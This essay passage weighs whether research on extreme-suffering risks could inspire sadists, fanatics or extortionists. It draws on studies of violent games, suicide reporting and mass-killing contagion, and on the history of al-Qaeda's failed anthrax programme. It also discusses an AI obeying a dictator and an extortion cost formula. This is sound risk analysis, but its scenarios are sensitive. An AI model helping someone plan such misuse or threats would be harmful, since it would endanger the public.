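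A more important gap for the argument about publishing is that the traits Althaus and Baumann tie most closely to seeking power, Machiavellianism and narcissism, don't involve wanting anyone to suffer. A narcissist wants admiration and may cause terrible suffering to get it, but an essay on s-risks would be of little use to him. Sadism is relevant because the four traits tend to occur together. This makes sadists more likely among such rulers than among the general public, but it doesn't show how common they are. The biographies that Althaus and Baumann cite describe personal sadism in Hitler and Mao, so people who enjoyed others' suffering have ruled large countries. Their known victims were mostly real or imagined enemies, which again points to conditional sadism.

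Ruling a large country isn't enough for an s-risk either, since even the worst regimes of the twentieth century fell far short of one. Althaus and Baumann's scenarios rely on future technology. In the most extreme one, a dictator controls an advanced AI that obeys him and can extend his own life indefinitely, so his rule never ends and nobody is left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann describe these scenarios as speculative. There is thus good evidence that someone who wants suffering could gain the power to cause it across a nation. Whether they could cause it on a larger scale depends on what technology makes possible and who gets hold of it.

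### Fanaticism

Althaus and Baumann also conceded that extremist ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than individual personalities have. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people were already working against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, so newcomers could add less there. They also argued that malevolent people are drawn to such ideologies and make them worse. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for instance, broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but caused far less harm.

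*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives ideology a much larger role. It describes fanatics as having three characteristics: complete certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including extreme violence. A person can have one of these without the others. Hatred stays inert without a willingness to use violence, and people who aren't certain can still change their minds.

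The historical argument in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* rests on a count of deliberate mass killings since 1800. The essay identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst, and attributes 69 percent of all deaths from mass violence in the period to fanatical actors and 16 percent to non-fanatical ones. The classification involves a lot of judgment. The Second World War takes up three of the ten entries, for example, and the essay acknowledges that its writers aren't historians and are unsure about many of their labels, though they are confident of the overall pattern. One commenter objected that confident liberal worldviews can also lead to mass violence, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66 with Western encouragement.

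These figures only cover killing, though. The essay counts deliberate deaths because they reveal what the killers ultimately wanted, but a regime may kill a group simply to be rid of it, without caring how much its members suffer. The essay also mentions North Korea, where the death toll in recent decades is comparatively low and misery is widespread. The survey about creating a hell is better evidence of wanting others to suffer, because it was directly about suffering.

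Fanatics may still be a greater danger than sadists in one respect. Some people with sadistic urges are ashamed of them and, as *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes, would get rid of them if they could. A fanatic is proud of his belief that the wicked should suffer, and his ideology usually forbids him to question it. He can say it in public, recruit others and pass it on, none of which is easy with a private taste for cruelty. In the discussion under that post, its author adds that purely selfish people can often be paid to cause less suffering, but that bargaining with someone who values the suffering itself is much harder.

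The fanaticism essay estimates that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views, but that fanatical ideologies control only a small fraction of the world economy, less than they once did. Most of these people get their ideas about what the wicked deserve from scripture, party doctrine or one another, so they don't need s-risk research to make them want the wicked to suffer. If the research gave them anything, it would be the idea that technology might one day let them inflict that suffering.

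### Destruction instead of cruelty

People who want to end the world belong in a different category. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, uses the term "agential risks" for the dangers that arise when agents willing to destroy the world get the technology to do it. These are different from agential s-risks, despite the similar name. Torres sorts such agents by four possible goals, none of which is to increase suffering: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction.

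The classification also separates goals from motives, so two people can pursue the same goal for opposite reasons. One man might want humanity gone because he hates people, and another out of pity, having concluded that this is the only sure way to end suffering. Vollmer and colleagues had the second man in mind, not a sadist, when they wrote their 2019 guidelines for writing about s-risks.

A reader in despair might accept a strict version of suffering-focused ethics, read that the future may contain suffering on a vast scale, and infer that an empty world would be better than the one to come and that he is entitled to bring it about. The last step is the weakest. A view about which outcomes are good doesn't by itself permit anyone to kill people to achieve them, and most people who hold such views also accept duties not to harm others. But he may not consider that, and every premise he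 needs appears in published work that was meant to encourage compassion.

A consistent sadist would try to stop anyone who wanted to destroy humanity to prevent suffering, because the dead can't suffer. A disutilitarian would want humanity to survive and multiply, and a retributivist who believes in endless punishment would need his victims alive. Those who want more suffering and those who want to destroy humanity would therefore use different parts of a text. Leaving out the details of a scenario might keep useful information from the first group, but it wouldn't hinder the second, who need only the conclusion that the future will be bad.

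Real people are less consistent, and someone cruel and reckless enough might cause extinction without intending it. Buhler raises the possibility that sadism goes together with traits that make an agent worse at preserving civilisation. A world with fewer sadists might then be more likely to survive and spread, and a larger future with more agents has more room for conflict and for suffering on a vast scale. He offers this as a reason to be unsure that reducing sadism always reduces s-risks, and doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

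## Can writing about extreme suffering make people want it?

Buhler uses the term "saliency hazard" for the risk that work against sadism could increase it. He sees this as the main reason to doubt that efforts to reduce sadists' power would even do that.

### The saliency hazard

By default, it seems very improbable that anyone would ever create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. But most ways of working against this possibility, including research on it, give more prominence to the values and ideas that lead to sadism. If that prominence helps them spread, some people may adopt them and others may hold them more strongly. The work would then increase the danger it addresses. Buhler thinks it isn't obvious whether the effect on balance would be good or bad.

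The low starting probability supports this argument less than it seems to. The fact that an event is unlikely is no reason to think that writing about it makes it more likely. That depends on whether the writing makes sadistic values more prominent and whether people adopt values because they are prominent.

It is uncertain whether writing about extreme suffering can make people want it, partly because nobody has worked out which values and ideas have that effect. Buhler lists which ones do as an open question and, in *Understanding Sadism*, suggests one candidate, the glorification of suffering, as in "no pain no gain" or the claim that suffering gives life meaning. S-risk essays condemn suffering rather than glorify it, but they do draw attention to the idea that some people want others to suffer and might one day get their wish. A reader would have to find that idea attractive even though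 the text condemns it. This could happen, but it needs evidence, and Buhler doesn't claim to have any. He asks whether there are historical data on what happened to sadism and similar traits once they became well known, and whether surveys, experiments or comparable cases could help.

Prominence also appears twice in his list of what sadism needs to gain influence, first as a factor in how many sadists there are and how strong their preferences are, and then as a factor in whether existing sadists see a reason to seek power and know how to get it.

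### A new wish, a stronger wish or an act

People who worry that a text might "encourage" sadism could mean any of three effects. The text could make a reader want others to suffer when he didn't before. It could strengthen a wish he already had, so that a man who used to enjoy his rival's bad luck now wants the rival tormented. Or it could leave his wishes unchanged but lead him to act on them, by making the act seem possible, normal or worth the trouble.

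The number of people at risk differs in each case. Almost anyone could in principle come to want more suffering, though most people would presumably resist. If weak forms of sadism are as common as Buhler believes, many readers have sadistic tendencies that a text could strengthen. Very few people already have a strong wish for suffering and need only a prompt to act on it, but they are the closest to doing harm.

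Researchers also need different methods to detect these effects. A questionnaire can pick up new or stronger wishes, but it would miss a man who has always wanted to hurt people and has just decided to do it. Crime statistics would include him, but they wouldn't show how long he had wanted to do it.

All three effects could also go the other way. Buhler suggests in a footnote that discussion might persuade everyone that most forms of sadism are horrible, and that people with sadistic tendencies might then overcome them. He gives no evidence for this either. It seems most plausible for people who care what others think of them or who already dislike this side of themselves. Discussion would probably have little effect on a fanatic, who calls his wish justice and wouldn't recognise it in an essay against sadism. Social pressure might also stop people from acting on a wish, or from admitting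 to it, without weakening the wish.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reading s-risk research makes people want extreme suffering. The closest evidence comes from studies of violent games and of news about suicide and mass killings.

### Violent games

Greitemeyer and Sagioglou's 2017 study is the closest to the question because it measured sadism itself. They asked people about everyday sadism and violent video games at two points in time. According to the summary in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* (Greitemeyer, Weiß and Heuberger, 2018), people who scored higher on sadism at the start played violent games more at the second measurement, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had played at first. Violent play also predicted more sadism later.

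Buhler cites the effect of play on sadism as "solid evidence". He thinks it supports the idea that repeated exposure to suffering gets people used to it or teaches them to enjoy it, or that it strengthens sadism by feeding other traits, such as anger.

Calling this evidence "solid" seems too generous. Measuring people twice is better than measuring them once because it shows which change came first. But the players chose their own games, so something else could explain both changes. For example, someone who joins a crueller group of friends might start playing their favourite games within a week and only later become crueller himself.

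The average score on a sadism questionnaire can also rise without anyone coming to want suffering. In a later sample of 242 people, Greitemeyer and colleagues found an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most respondents rejected statements like "I enjoy physically hurting people". If some of them went from rejecting such a statement strongly to rejecting it mildly, the average would rise. The same rise could also come from a few people acquiring a new wish for suffering, or from many people's existing wish growing slightly stronger.

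The evidence that sadists seek out violent games is better. Greitemeyer and colleagues showed the same 242 people trailers for three games. Sadism had a correlation of 0.34 with liking the violent one, *Mortal Kombat X*, and 0.02 with liking a shooting game in which players fire ink. The correlation was slightly negative for the life simulation *The Sims 4*. In a second study, 216 Austrian students played *Grand Theft Auto* for ten minutes, and the researchers randomly assigned them to fight the police or do a triathlon. After the violent version, more sadistic players reported a better mood, adjusting for their mood beforehand. To the researchers' surprise, more sadistic players also reported a better mood after the triathlon.

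The wider dispute over violent games is mostly about aggression, which people can show without wanting anyone to suffer. On one side, Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, writes that meta-analyses have shown that playing makes people more aggressive, and argues that the effect spreads to their friends. He surveyed 980 people twice about themselves and their friends. Those whose friends played more violent games at the start were more aggressive later, even after accounting for their own earlier aggression. The study relied on participants' impressions of their friends, and people also choose friends who resemble them.

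By contrast, a randomised experiment by Simone Kühn and her team found that a violent video game had virtually no effect on aggression or helpful behaviour, as Ellwood (2021) reports in *Longitudinal study finds no evidence that violent video games lead to aggression* on PsyPost, a psychology news site. The team suspected that earlier experiments, which mostly tested people straight after a short session, had only shown that aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily for a while. They assigned adults aged 18 to 45 to play *Grand Theft Auto V* for at least half an hour a day for two months, to play *The Sims 3* for as long, or to play nothing.

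Two studies of young people also suggest that aggressive people choose violent games more than the games make people aggressive. *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression* (Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues, 2015) followed 276 German players aged 14 to 21 for a year and reported evidence that aggressive adolescents pick violent games. Researchers who followed Czech adolescents found little sign that the games made them more aggressive. But many participants dropped out, and PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence linking violent video games to increased aggression* notes that it is hard to rate how violent a game is when players decide how much violence to commit.

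The Kühn experiment is the best designed of these studies, because random assignment rules out outside causes such as crueller friends. Its results make it unlikely that two months of simulated violence has much effect on the average adult. But a few people could still react strongly without changing the average much, and the experiment measured aggression rather than sadism, so it doesn't refute the 2017 result. The evidence that violent entertainment makes people more sadistic therefore comes from one observational study.

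### News about suicide

Researchers have published more than 150 studies on how media coverage affects suicide. These studies usually measure the number of deaths, which is much harder to misread than a questionnaire. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the 31 eligible studies that had compared the number of suicides before and after news reports, over periods of up to two months. Its main results are based on the 20 studies with less risk of bias.

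| Kind of report | Change in suicides afterwards | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A celebrity's suicide | 13% more in total | 8% to 18% more | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | 30% more by the same method | 18% to 44% more | 11 |
| Any report about suicide, per extra article | 0.2% more in total | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more | 5 |

Total deaths rose along with deaths by the reported method, which suggests that the increase was not just people who would have died anyway choosing a different method. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues therefore think that the reports do more than pass on information. They suggest that vulnerable people identify with the celebrity, and that repeated coverage can make suicide look like a normal way to deal with trouble.

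The 13 percent estimate may be a bit high. Studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published literature, and results vary a lot between studies. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and the estimate falls to 10 percent if only the best of the three is included. Counts from before and after an event also can't prove what caused the change. Still, most researchers seem to accept that the effect is real. Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* and concluded that the vast majority point to a causal link.

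It is less clear whether coverage gives people suicidal thoughts or makes them act on thoughts they already had. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 4 percent of American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. With so many people already at risk, coverage could raise the number of deaths without giving suicidal thoughts to anyone who didn't already have them. They also cite studies of individuals in which coverage worsened mood and suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had contemplated suicide before. Coverage therefore seems to strengthen existing suicidal thoughts more than it creates new ones.

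*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* presents a model that divides the population into people who are thinking about suicide and people who aren't, and estimates how strongly each group reacted to Robin Williams's death in 2014. Among those already thinking about suicide, the estimated rate at which the news led to deaths tripled. Among everyone else, the estimated rate at which the news led to suicidal thoughts rose more than a thousandfold. Taken at face value, this means that news can lead many people to think about suicide who weren't doing so before. But the researchers had no direct count of people with suicidal thoughts. Their model attributes a surge in calls to a crisis line to an increase in such people, and some of the callers may have had these thoughts for years and only then decided to ask for help.

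Some coverage may prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues write that stories about people who recovered from suicidal thoughts might have this effect, unlike stories about attempts or deaths. There is less evidence for this effect than for the harm. Sisask and Värnik reviewed 56 articles in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (2012) and found more research on how irresponsible reports provoke suicides than on how good ones protect people.

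In Vienna in 1987, a suicide-prevention association persuaded newspapers to report less on suicides in one setting. Suicides in that setting then fell by 75 percent and stayed low for five years, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, which also warns that this doesn't confirm that the change in reporting caused the fall. Because the campaign mostly reduced coverage, it is better evidence for reporting less than for telling hopeful stories.

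The Papageno effect is the most encouraging precedent for Buhler's footnote, because it suggests that writing about a dangerous subject can leave people safer. But the stories that seem to help are about someone who had suicidal thoughts and overcame them. S-risk researchers write about what cruel people might do, and hardly ever about a person who had sadistic urges and learned to live without acting on them.

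### Mass killings

Mass killers are closer to the people this worry is about, because they want to harm others. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, tested whether one such crime makes another more likely. They collected dates of American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four victims, and fitted this model:

expected killings on day *t* = *N*₀(*t*) + *N*ₛ × Σ *P*(*t* | *tᵢ*)

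Here *N*₀(*t*) is the expected number of killings on day *t* without contagion. Each earlier killing, on day *tᵢ*, adds a temporary risk *P* that is highest immediately afterwards and then fades. *N*ₛ is the average number of further killings that one killing inspires, which is zero if there is no contagion.

For the 176 killings with firearms, the best estimate of *N*ₛ was 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), which would mean that, over the long run, about three in ten of these killings would not have happened without an earlier one. The added risk lasted 13 days on average. For 188 school shootings, *N*ₛ was 0.22. Killings close together in time weren't especially close in location, which fits the idea that national news spreads the effect, though Towers and colleagues didn't measure news coverage.

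They found no significant contagion for shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggest that these are too common to cause a sensation. Their figures don't really support this, because the estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, but with a wider margin of error that just reached zero. The data are compatible with no contagion and also with as much contagion as for mass killings.

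Lankford and Tomek used the same data in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2017) and found no short-term contagion. They compared the clusters of real killings with those in 500 random sets of dates, and also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They acknowledged that copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that this test could hardly have detected contagion even if it existed. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings happened within 14 days of the previous one. That share should be about 69 percent if the dates were random and about 71 percent if the contagion model were right. Contagion produces more killings in the first few days than random dates would, and fewer after about a week, so the differences mostly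 cancel out over two weeks. A sample of 232 killings is too small to distinguish 69 percent from 71 percent.

That argument seems right, even though the people making it were defending their own result. It explains why the counting test failed to find an effect, but it doesn't address the comparison by public attention, which is more relevant to the claim that publicity is the cause. A cluster of killings can also have another cause that lasts a few weeks.

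Later studies haven't settled the matter. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, applied a more flexible model to four mass shooting datasets and attributed roughly 46 to 90 percent of the shootings to earlier ones. Such high figures are hard to believe. The model assumes that the rate of shootings not caused by contagion stays constant over the years, so if shootings became more common for any other reason, the model would tend to attribute the increase to contagion.

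Studies that directly measured media coverage disagree. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* reports a significant association between online coverage of the most recent mass shooting and later ones, but couldn't rule out that older, more famous cases had confused the result. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on how media may shape the form of certain killings, reports that Fox and colleagues found that shootings increase coverage but coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. It also points out that a particular killer can have modelled himself on an earlier one even if publicity doesn't change the national rate of killings.

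The same paper describes the criminologist Ray Surette's work on what offenders take from the media. A minority of prisoners say they have tried a crime they had seen in the media, and they usually copied a technique. Surette concludes that copycat crime is more common where the aim is money or property and usable instructions help. It is rarer in violence that expresses a feeling, because few people have the motive. If he is right, people are more likely to learn how to do something from the media than to start wanting to do it.

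### How far the results transfer to research essays

A suicidal person usually wants their own pain to stop, which is very different from wanting others to suffer. A violent game makes its player commit simulated violence and rewards them for it. An s-risk essay differs from news reports in its audience, tone, the fame it offers and how easily a reader could imitate what it describes.

Research on suffering risks is less likely to cause harm because few people read it. A 13 percent rise in suicides after a celebrity's death is detectable because millions of people hear the news and about 4 percent of adults are already at risk. An essay on a specialist forum might have a few thousand readers, and perhaps none of them strongly wants mass suffering. Even if the essay affected each reader as much as a news report does, it would most likely change nobody's behaviour.

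Self-selection could offset some of this advantage, because people who enjoy cruelty look for it. A text about terrible suffering might attract more sadists than a random sample would contain. But the sadists in Greitemeyer's study liked the violent game and were, if anything, put off by *The Sims*. A twenty-page essay on political institutions also has little of the violence they enjoy. Self-selection is more of a concern for vivid passages and for retellings of the research as horror stories.

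A disapproving tone probably protects readers less than a researcher might hope. News reports on mass killings almost always condemn the killer, so if these crimes are contagious at all, condemnation isn't enough to prevent imitation. Reports on a celebrity's suicide, by contrast, tend to mourn and praise the person who died.

Writing about suffering abstractly seems to be a better safeguard than expressing disapproval of it. Suicides rose by 17 percent after the deaths of entertainers and by 8 percent after those of other celebrities, which fits the idea that people imitate someone they identify with. An essay about future risks usually has no such person. Its closest equivalent in the suicide research is general reporting, for which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the studies looked at the next day or week, and values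 could change much more slowly. The upper limit of 0.8 percent is also per article, so ten extra articles could still mean a rise of about 8 percent. General reporting also includes both harmful and helpful reports, whose effects may cancel out.

A potential killer can see from earlier cases that his name and picture would be widely published, and the prospect of fame gives him a reason to act. Reading about s-risks makes nobody famous. This difference also reduces the danger, mainly by removing a motive for acting on an existing wish to cause suffering. Someone who craves notoriety might enjoy learning that researchers fear people like him, but few others would hear about it.

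Imitation is also much harder, because one person can commit a mass killing but no reader could cause an s-risk with anything that exists today. This protects very well against sudden copying, but less well against new or stronger wishes for suffering, because a reader could form such a wish now and gain power thirty years later. None of the studies could detect such a delayed effect, since the suicide studies stop after two months and the longest of the game studies with a stated length lasted a year. But the wish would have to last those thirty years, and Towers estimates that the influence of a mass killing fades in about two weeks.

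## Does worst-case analysis give malicious actors new ideas?

An analysis of worst-case outcomes can give a reader useful information without changing what they want. Whether it does depends on what the reader already knows and how specific the analysis is. The most general kind points out that a type of outcome is possible. A more specific analysis might also explain why someone would want that outcome, or how they could use the prospect of it as leverage over other people. The most specific kind would explain how to bring the outcome about.

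Almost everyone is already familiar with the general idea of extreme suffering on a vast scale. Billions of people grew up with some idea of hell, where the torment lasts longer than in any scenario an s-risk researcher has proposed. Schools teach the worst atrocities of the twentieth century, and cruel futures are common in science fiction. S-risk research adds the claim that technology might one day make suffering on such a scale achievable. Someone who believes in hell may never have considered that people could create something like it, and even one sentence suggesting this can be enough to create an idea hazard.

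A dictator might think of a harmful use for a powerful new technology himself, and he would probably hear about the technology from his advisers long before he came across a forum essay. A lone reader with no technical knowledge is more likely to learn something, but he is the least able to act on it. The readers to worry about most are those in between, who have some power and want to hurt people but haven't thought of using that power to do it.

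### The al-Qaeda memo

In one well-known case, a warning reached an enemy. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who had been reading a book about biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri as writing that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them.

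The center suggests that he may have been thinking of William Cohen. In 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little of a biological agent could devastate Washington. A photograph of this allegedly also turned up in Afghanistan.

Bostrom argued that public worry about a weapon could steer attackers towards it, but he cited no attacker who had been influenced this way. Zawahiri said that he had been, in a private message to a colleague, where he had little reason to try to impress outsiders. He still had a reason to exaggerate, because the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for funding it, and he was writing to the man with whom he would start the programme a month later.

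Taken literally, his sentence is also hard to believe. The structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, adds that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. If he is right, the group got the general idea from that attack rather than from a warning.

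In March 1999, before Zawahiri wrote his message, a London-based Arabic newspaper reported that al-Qaeda already had biological weapons (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*). The report relied on confessions by defendants before an Egyptian military court, which is poor evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with a programme that started from a book a few weeks later.

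These accounts are compatible if Zawahiri meant biological weapons in particular. The group already wanted to cause mass death, and the warnings may have helped it choose a weapon, which would be an attention hazard. The memo is decent evidence that this can happen, but it isn't evidence that a warning can make anyone want mass death.

The programme didn't get far. Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who wrote that he couldn't obtain a dangerous strain and needed more money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The microbiologist's replacement, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion. When he later tried to restart the work in Indonesia, the scientist he approached refused to help.

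Harmouch gives a more alarming account, in which the two men did obtain strains and only the invasion stopped them. The Combating Terrorism Center draws on the microbiologist's own letters and on interviews with intelligence officers, which makes its version of the first phase more convincing. Less is known about the second phase. According to Harmouch, the successor told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work was a success, but they were his employers, so he may have exaggerated. Harmouch also acknowledges that al-Qaeda has never successfully attacked the United States with a weapon of mass destruction.

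So the warnings were apparently wrong about how easy the weapons were to make, which was the point that had interested Zawahiri. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and better equipment than al-Qaeda, and in 1993 it released a harmless vaccine strain over Tokyo by mistake. A false claim doesn't strictly count as an information hazard. An exaggerated warning might even waste an enemy's time, though nobody should rely on that, and al-Qaeda wasted very little money. The memo is a better argument against overstating how feasible the worst outcomes are than against mentioning them.

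Al-Qaeda was also at war with the United States, so it had good reason to study the fears that the US defence secretary described on television. He was talking about a weapon that already existed. S-risk researchers write for a small audience about technologies that don't exist yet, and they have no known enemies who follow their work to learn what they fear.

Silence would have had drawbacks too. Harmouch recalls that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed them partly on a failure of imagination, and she urges governments to use more imagination. She runs a security consultancy, so she has some incentive to make threats look frightening. But she reasonably points out that new technology is lowering the barriers that stopped al-Qaeda in 1999. A published essay remains available, so an idea that its first malicious readers couldn't use can become useful to later ones.

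### Telling powerful people what AI could do

Thane Ruthenis raised a similar worry about AI in a LessWrong post, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022). Ruthenis supposes that researchers have learned to make a powerful AI pursue whatever goal they choose. They could direct it towards the happiness of all thinking beings, but the same method would work for any other goal. Ruthenis fears that people with terrible goals will realise this in time to use it.

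He thinks that an AI is very unlikely to create extreme suffering by accident. Specifying a perfect world would take many thousands of bits of information, and he reckons that a hell would take about as many, because it is the same specification with the sign reversed. Developers who couldn't specify a perfect world would end up with an AI that had more or less random goals and killed everyone quickly. Anyone able to build a hell could also build a utopia, so a hell would almost have to be deliberate.

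That symmetry is doubtful. Creating a good world requires getting many things right at once, but getting a few things badly wrong might be enough to create a world of suffering. If so, a hell could become possible before a utopia. This would weaken Ruthenis's reassurance about accidents. It would also make his fear about deliberate misuse more serious, because a malicious developer could succeed with cruder tools.

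Ruthenis thinks the dangerous knowledge has three parts: that an AI can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, that intelligence gives enormous power, and that human preferences are complicated. Someone who understands all three will ask whose preferences the AI should serve, and may decide alone. Ruthenis doesn't trust governments, the rich or the general public with that question. He would tell them only that more capable AI is dangerous, which he thinks is enough to get it regulated. He would leave the decision to a small group of altruistic people, probably from his own community, though he admits that this makes him feel like a supervillain.

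One commenter asked "Who is it that actually prefers that future?" and argued that most people want good things for humanity in the abstract. Ruthenis answered that a lot of people want terrible fates for groups they hate. The survey about creating a hell for the wicked suggests he is at least partly right. Another commenter thought people are mostly vicious when they feel threatened, and that nobody in control of such an AI would feel threatened for long. Ruthenis replied that the person might never look at the hell he had ordered, so nothing would prompt him to change his mind.

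The same commenter thought governments would probably realize what AI could do for them before the very end. If they are going to find out anyway, he argued, it would be better for them to have thought about the dangers first. Ruthenis has no good answer to this. Rulers have always asked what a new technology could do for them, and governments' interest in AI has grown a great deal since 2022. Keeping quiet would also leave everybody else less able to object when a ruler tried to take control of AI. Ruthenis says that an accurate understanding is very hard to pass on, that the effect of his post should be very small, and that he isn't sure he should have written it.

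### Studying dangerous people

Torres made the case for studying people who might want a catastrophe. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argues that a dangerous technology becomes an existential threat only when an agent uses it, through malice or mistake. Researchers had written a lot about the technologies but had neglected the agents. In a LessWrong post, *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (philosophytorres, 2017), Torres announced what Torres called a comprehensive list of real people who had expressed omnicidal urges, often with great intensity. In the 2018 article "Agential risks and information hazards", Torres asks whether studying dangerous agents is itself dangerous.

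Torres later described the early work on such agents as focused on their identities and motives, and a list like this fits that description. People trying to recognise such agents early are the most likely to need it. It could help them notice how widely motives vary, since anyone who looked only for hatred would miss a person who wants to end the world out of pity. A malicious reader would learn that others have felt as he does, which might encourage him, but the list wouldn't tell him how to do anything. The people on it also wanted everyone dead rather than in pain.

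He would also learn little about why someone might want suffering. Scripture, war propaganda and revenge stories give more reasons than any academic paper, and give them more persuasively. Disutilitarianism is the one motive that might be new to him, but it takes only a sentence to state, and anyone who has heard of utilitarianism can arrive at it by reversing the goal. A researcher can mention it with negligible danger, but doesn't need to write the best possible defence of it.

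### Extortion

The idea of making threats is very old. But an extortionist also needs to know what a particular victim cares about, and might learn that from a published essay.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a forum post that defends open discussion of s-risks, argues that knowing about s-risks is of little use to an extorter because simpler threats work better. If someone told the president of the United States that astronomical numbers of simulated beings would suffer unless he obeyed, the post argues, he would find the threat strange and ignore it. A reader of esoteric philosophy might take it more seriously, but a threat to his family, career or funding would also work on him, and anyone cruel enough to threaten simulated beings would be willing to make that threat instead. Cartels and authoritarian regimes already threaten torture, and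 people were threatening one another with eternal torment thousands of years ago.

This is convincing about ordinary criminals and victims, but less so about organisations with larger aims. Al-Qaeda had plenty of conventional threats available and still wanted unconventional weapons, partly for their leverage. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* lists deterrence among the group's reasons for wanting them. Harmouch quotes a 2023 book by Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, who considered it essential to possess such weapons even if their use depended on what the enemy did. The group also pointed to the economic and social disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it was learning about leverage from the news and didn't need a theory of extortion. It meant to threaten people its enemies already cared about, rather than simulated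 minds.

The argument also fails for some unusual victims. Someone who weighs up the costs of a threat will give in if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is how much giving in lowers the chance of the harm, *H* is how bad the harm would be in his view, and *C* is what giving in would cost him. With invented numbers, suppose that giving in to a threat against his career lowers the chance of losing it by half, and that the loss would be worth 1,000 units to him. He would pay up to 500 units to avoid it. Now suppose someone threatens him with suffering worth 10¹⁵ units. If he thinks that giving in lowers the chance by just one in a billion, he would pay up to a million. An extorter who wanted something worth 10,000 units to him could get it with the second threat but not with the first.

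Hardly anyone reasons like this, but those who do are presumably more common among people who read and write about s-risks. They may also publish *H*. Someone who publicly answers the question in Baumann's FAQ of how much happiness outweighs a unit of suffering reveals something about which threats would sway them. Such answers are hard to avoid, since people can't discuss priorities without saying what they value. An essay that worked out how to make particular people or institutions give in would be much harder to justify.

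The weak point in the extorter's calculation is *p*, the amount by which giving in reduces the chance of the harm. Giving in to a wild threat from a stranger doesn't clearly make the harm less likely. It shows the stranger and everyone else that such threats work, so there may be more of them. If giving in makes the harm more likely, *p* is negative, and an enormous *H* becomes an enormous reason to refuse. A policy of refusing can also discourage threats, but only if would-be extorters know about it, so this is one case where publishing could directly reduce the danger. Researchers who publicly explain why they wouldn't give in make themselves worse targets, provided extorters believe them.

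S-risk researchers are also poor targets for extortion at present, because their field is tiny and has little to hand over. That would change if heads of government, or AI systems that negotiate for them, came to care a great deal about the suffering of distant or artificial minds. The president in the example is safe from the threat because he doesn't care about simulated beings. If s-risk researchers persuade people like him to care, as many of them hope to, they will also give extortionists a reason to threaten him. This is no reason to keep him indifferent, but work on resisting extortion should come before the persuasion succeeds, and at least some of that work has to describe how the extortion would function.

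*ASI Already Knows About Torture* gives no example of anyone attempting a threat of this kind, and neither does a commenter who criticised the post. The commenter pointed out that public debate about this may lean towards too little caution. Someone who knows a good reason for worry would often have to describe the danger to explain it, and may prefer to say nothing. A lack of published counterarguments is therefore weak evidence that there are none. The post's author replied that private conversations with a number of people hadn't produced a convincing one either. This is some further evidence, although the most cautious people may have held back in private too.

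### Instructions

Al-Qaeda had the motive and the general idea for using biological weapons, and Zawahiri was convinced of their destructive power. It failed because it didn't know how to make them and couldn't recruit people who did. The Combating Terrorism Center noted that, as of 2009, the manuals jihadists shared online barely covered biological weapons. Instructions are probably the most valuable thing a publication could contain for an actor who is already willing to use such weapons.

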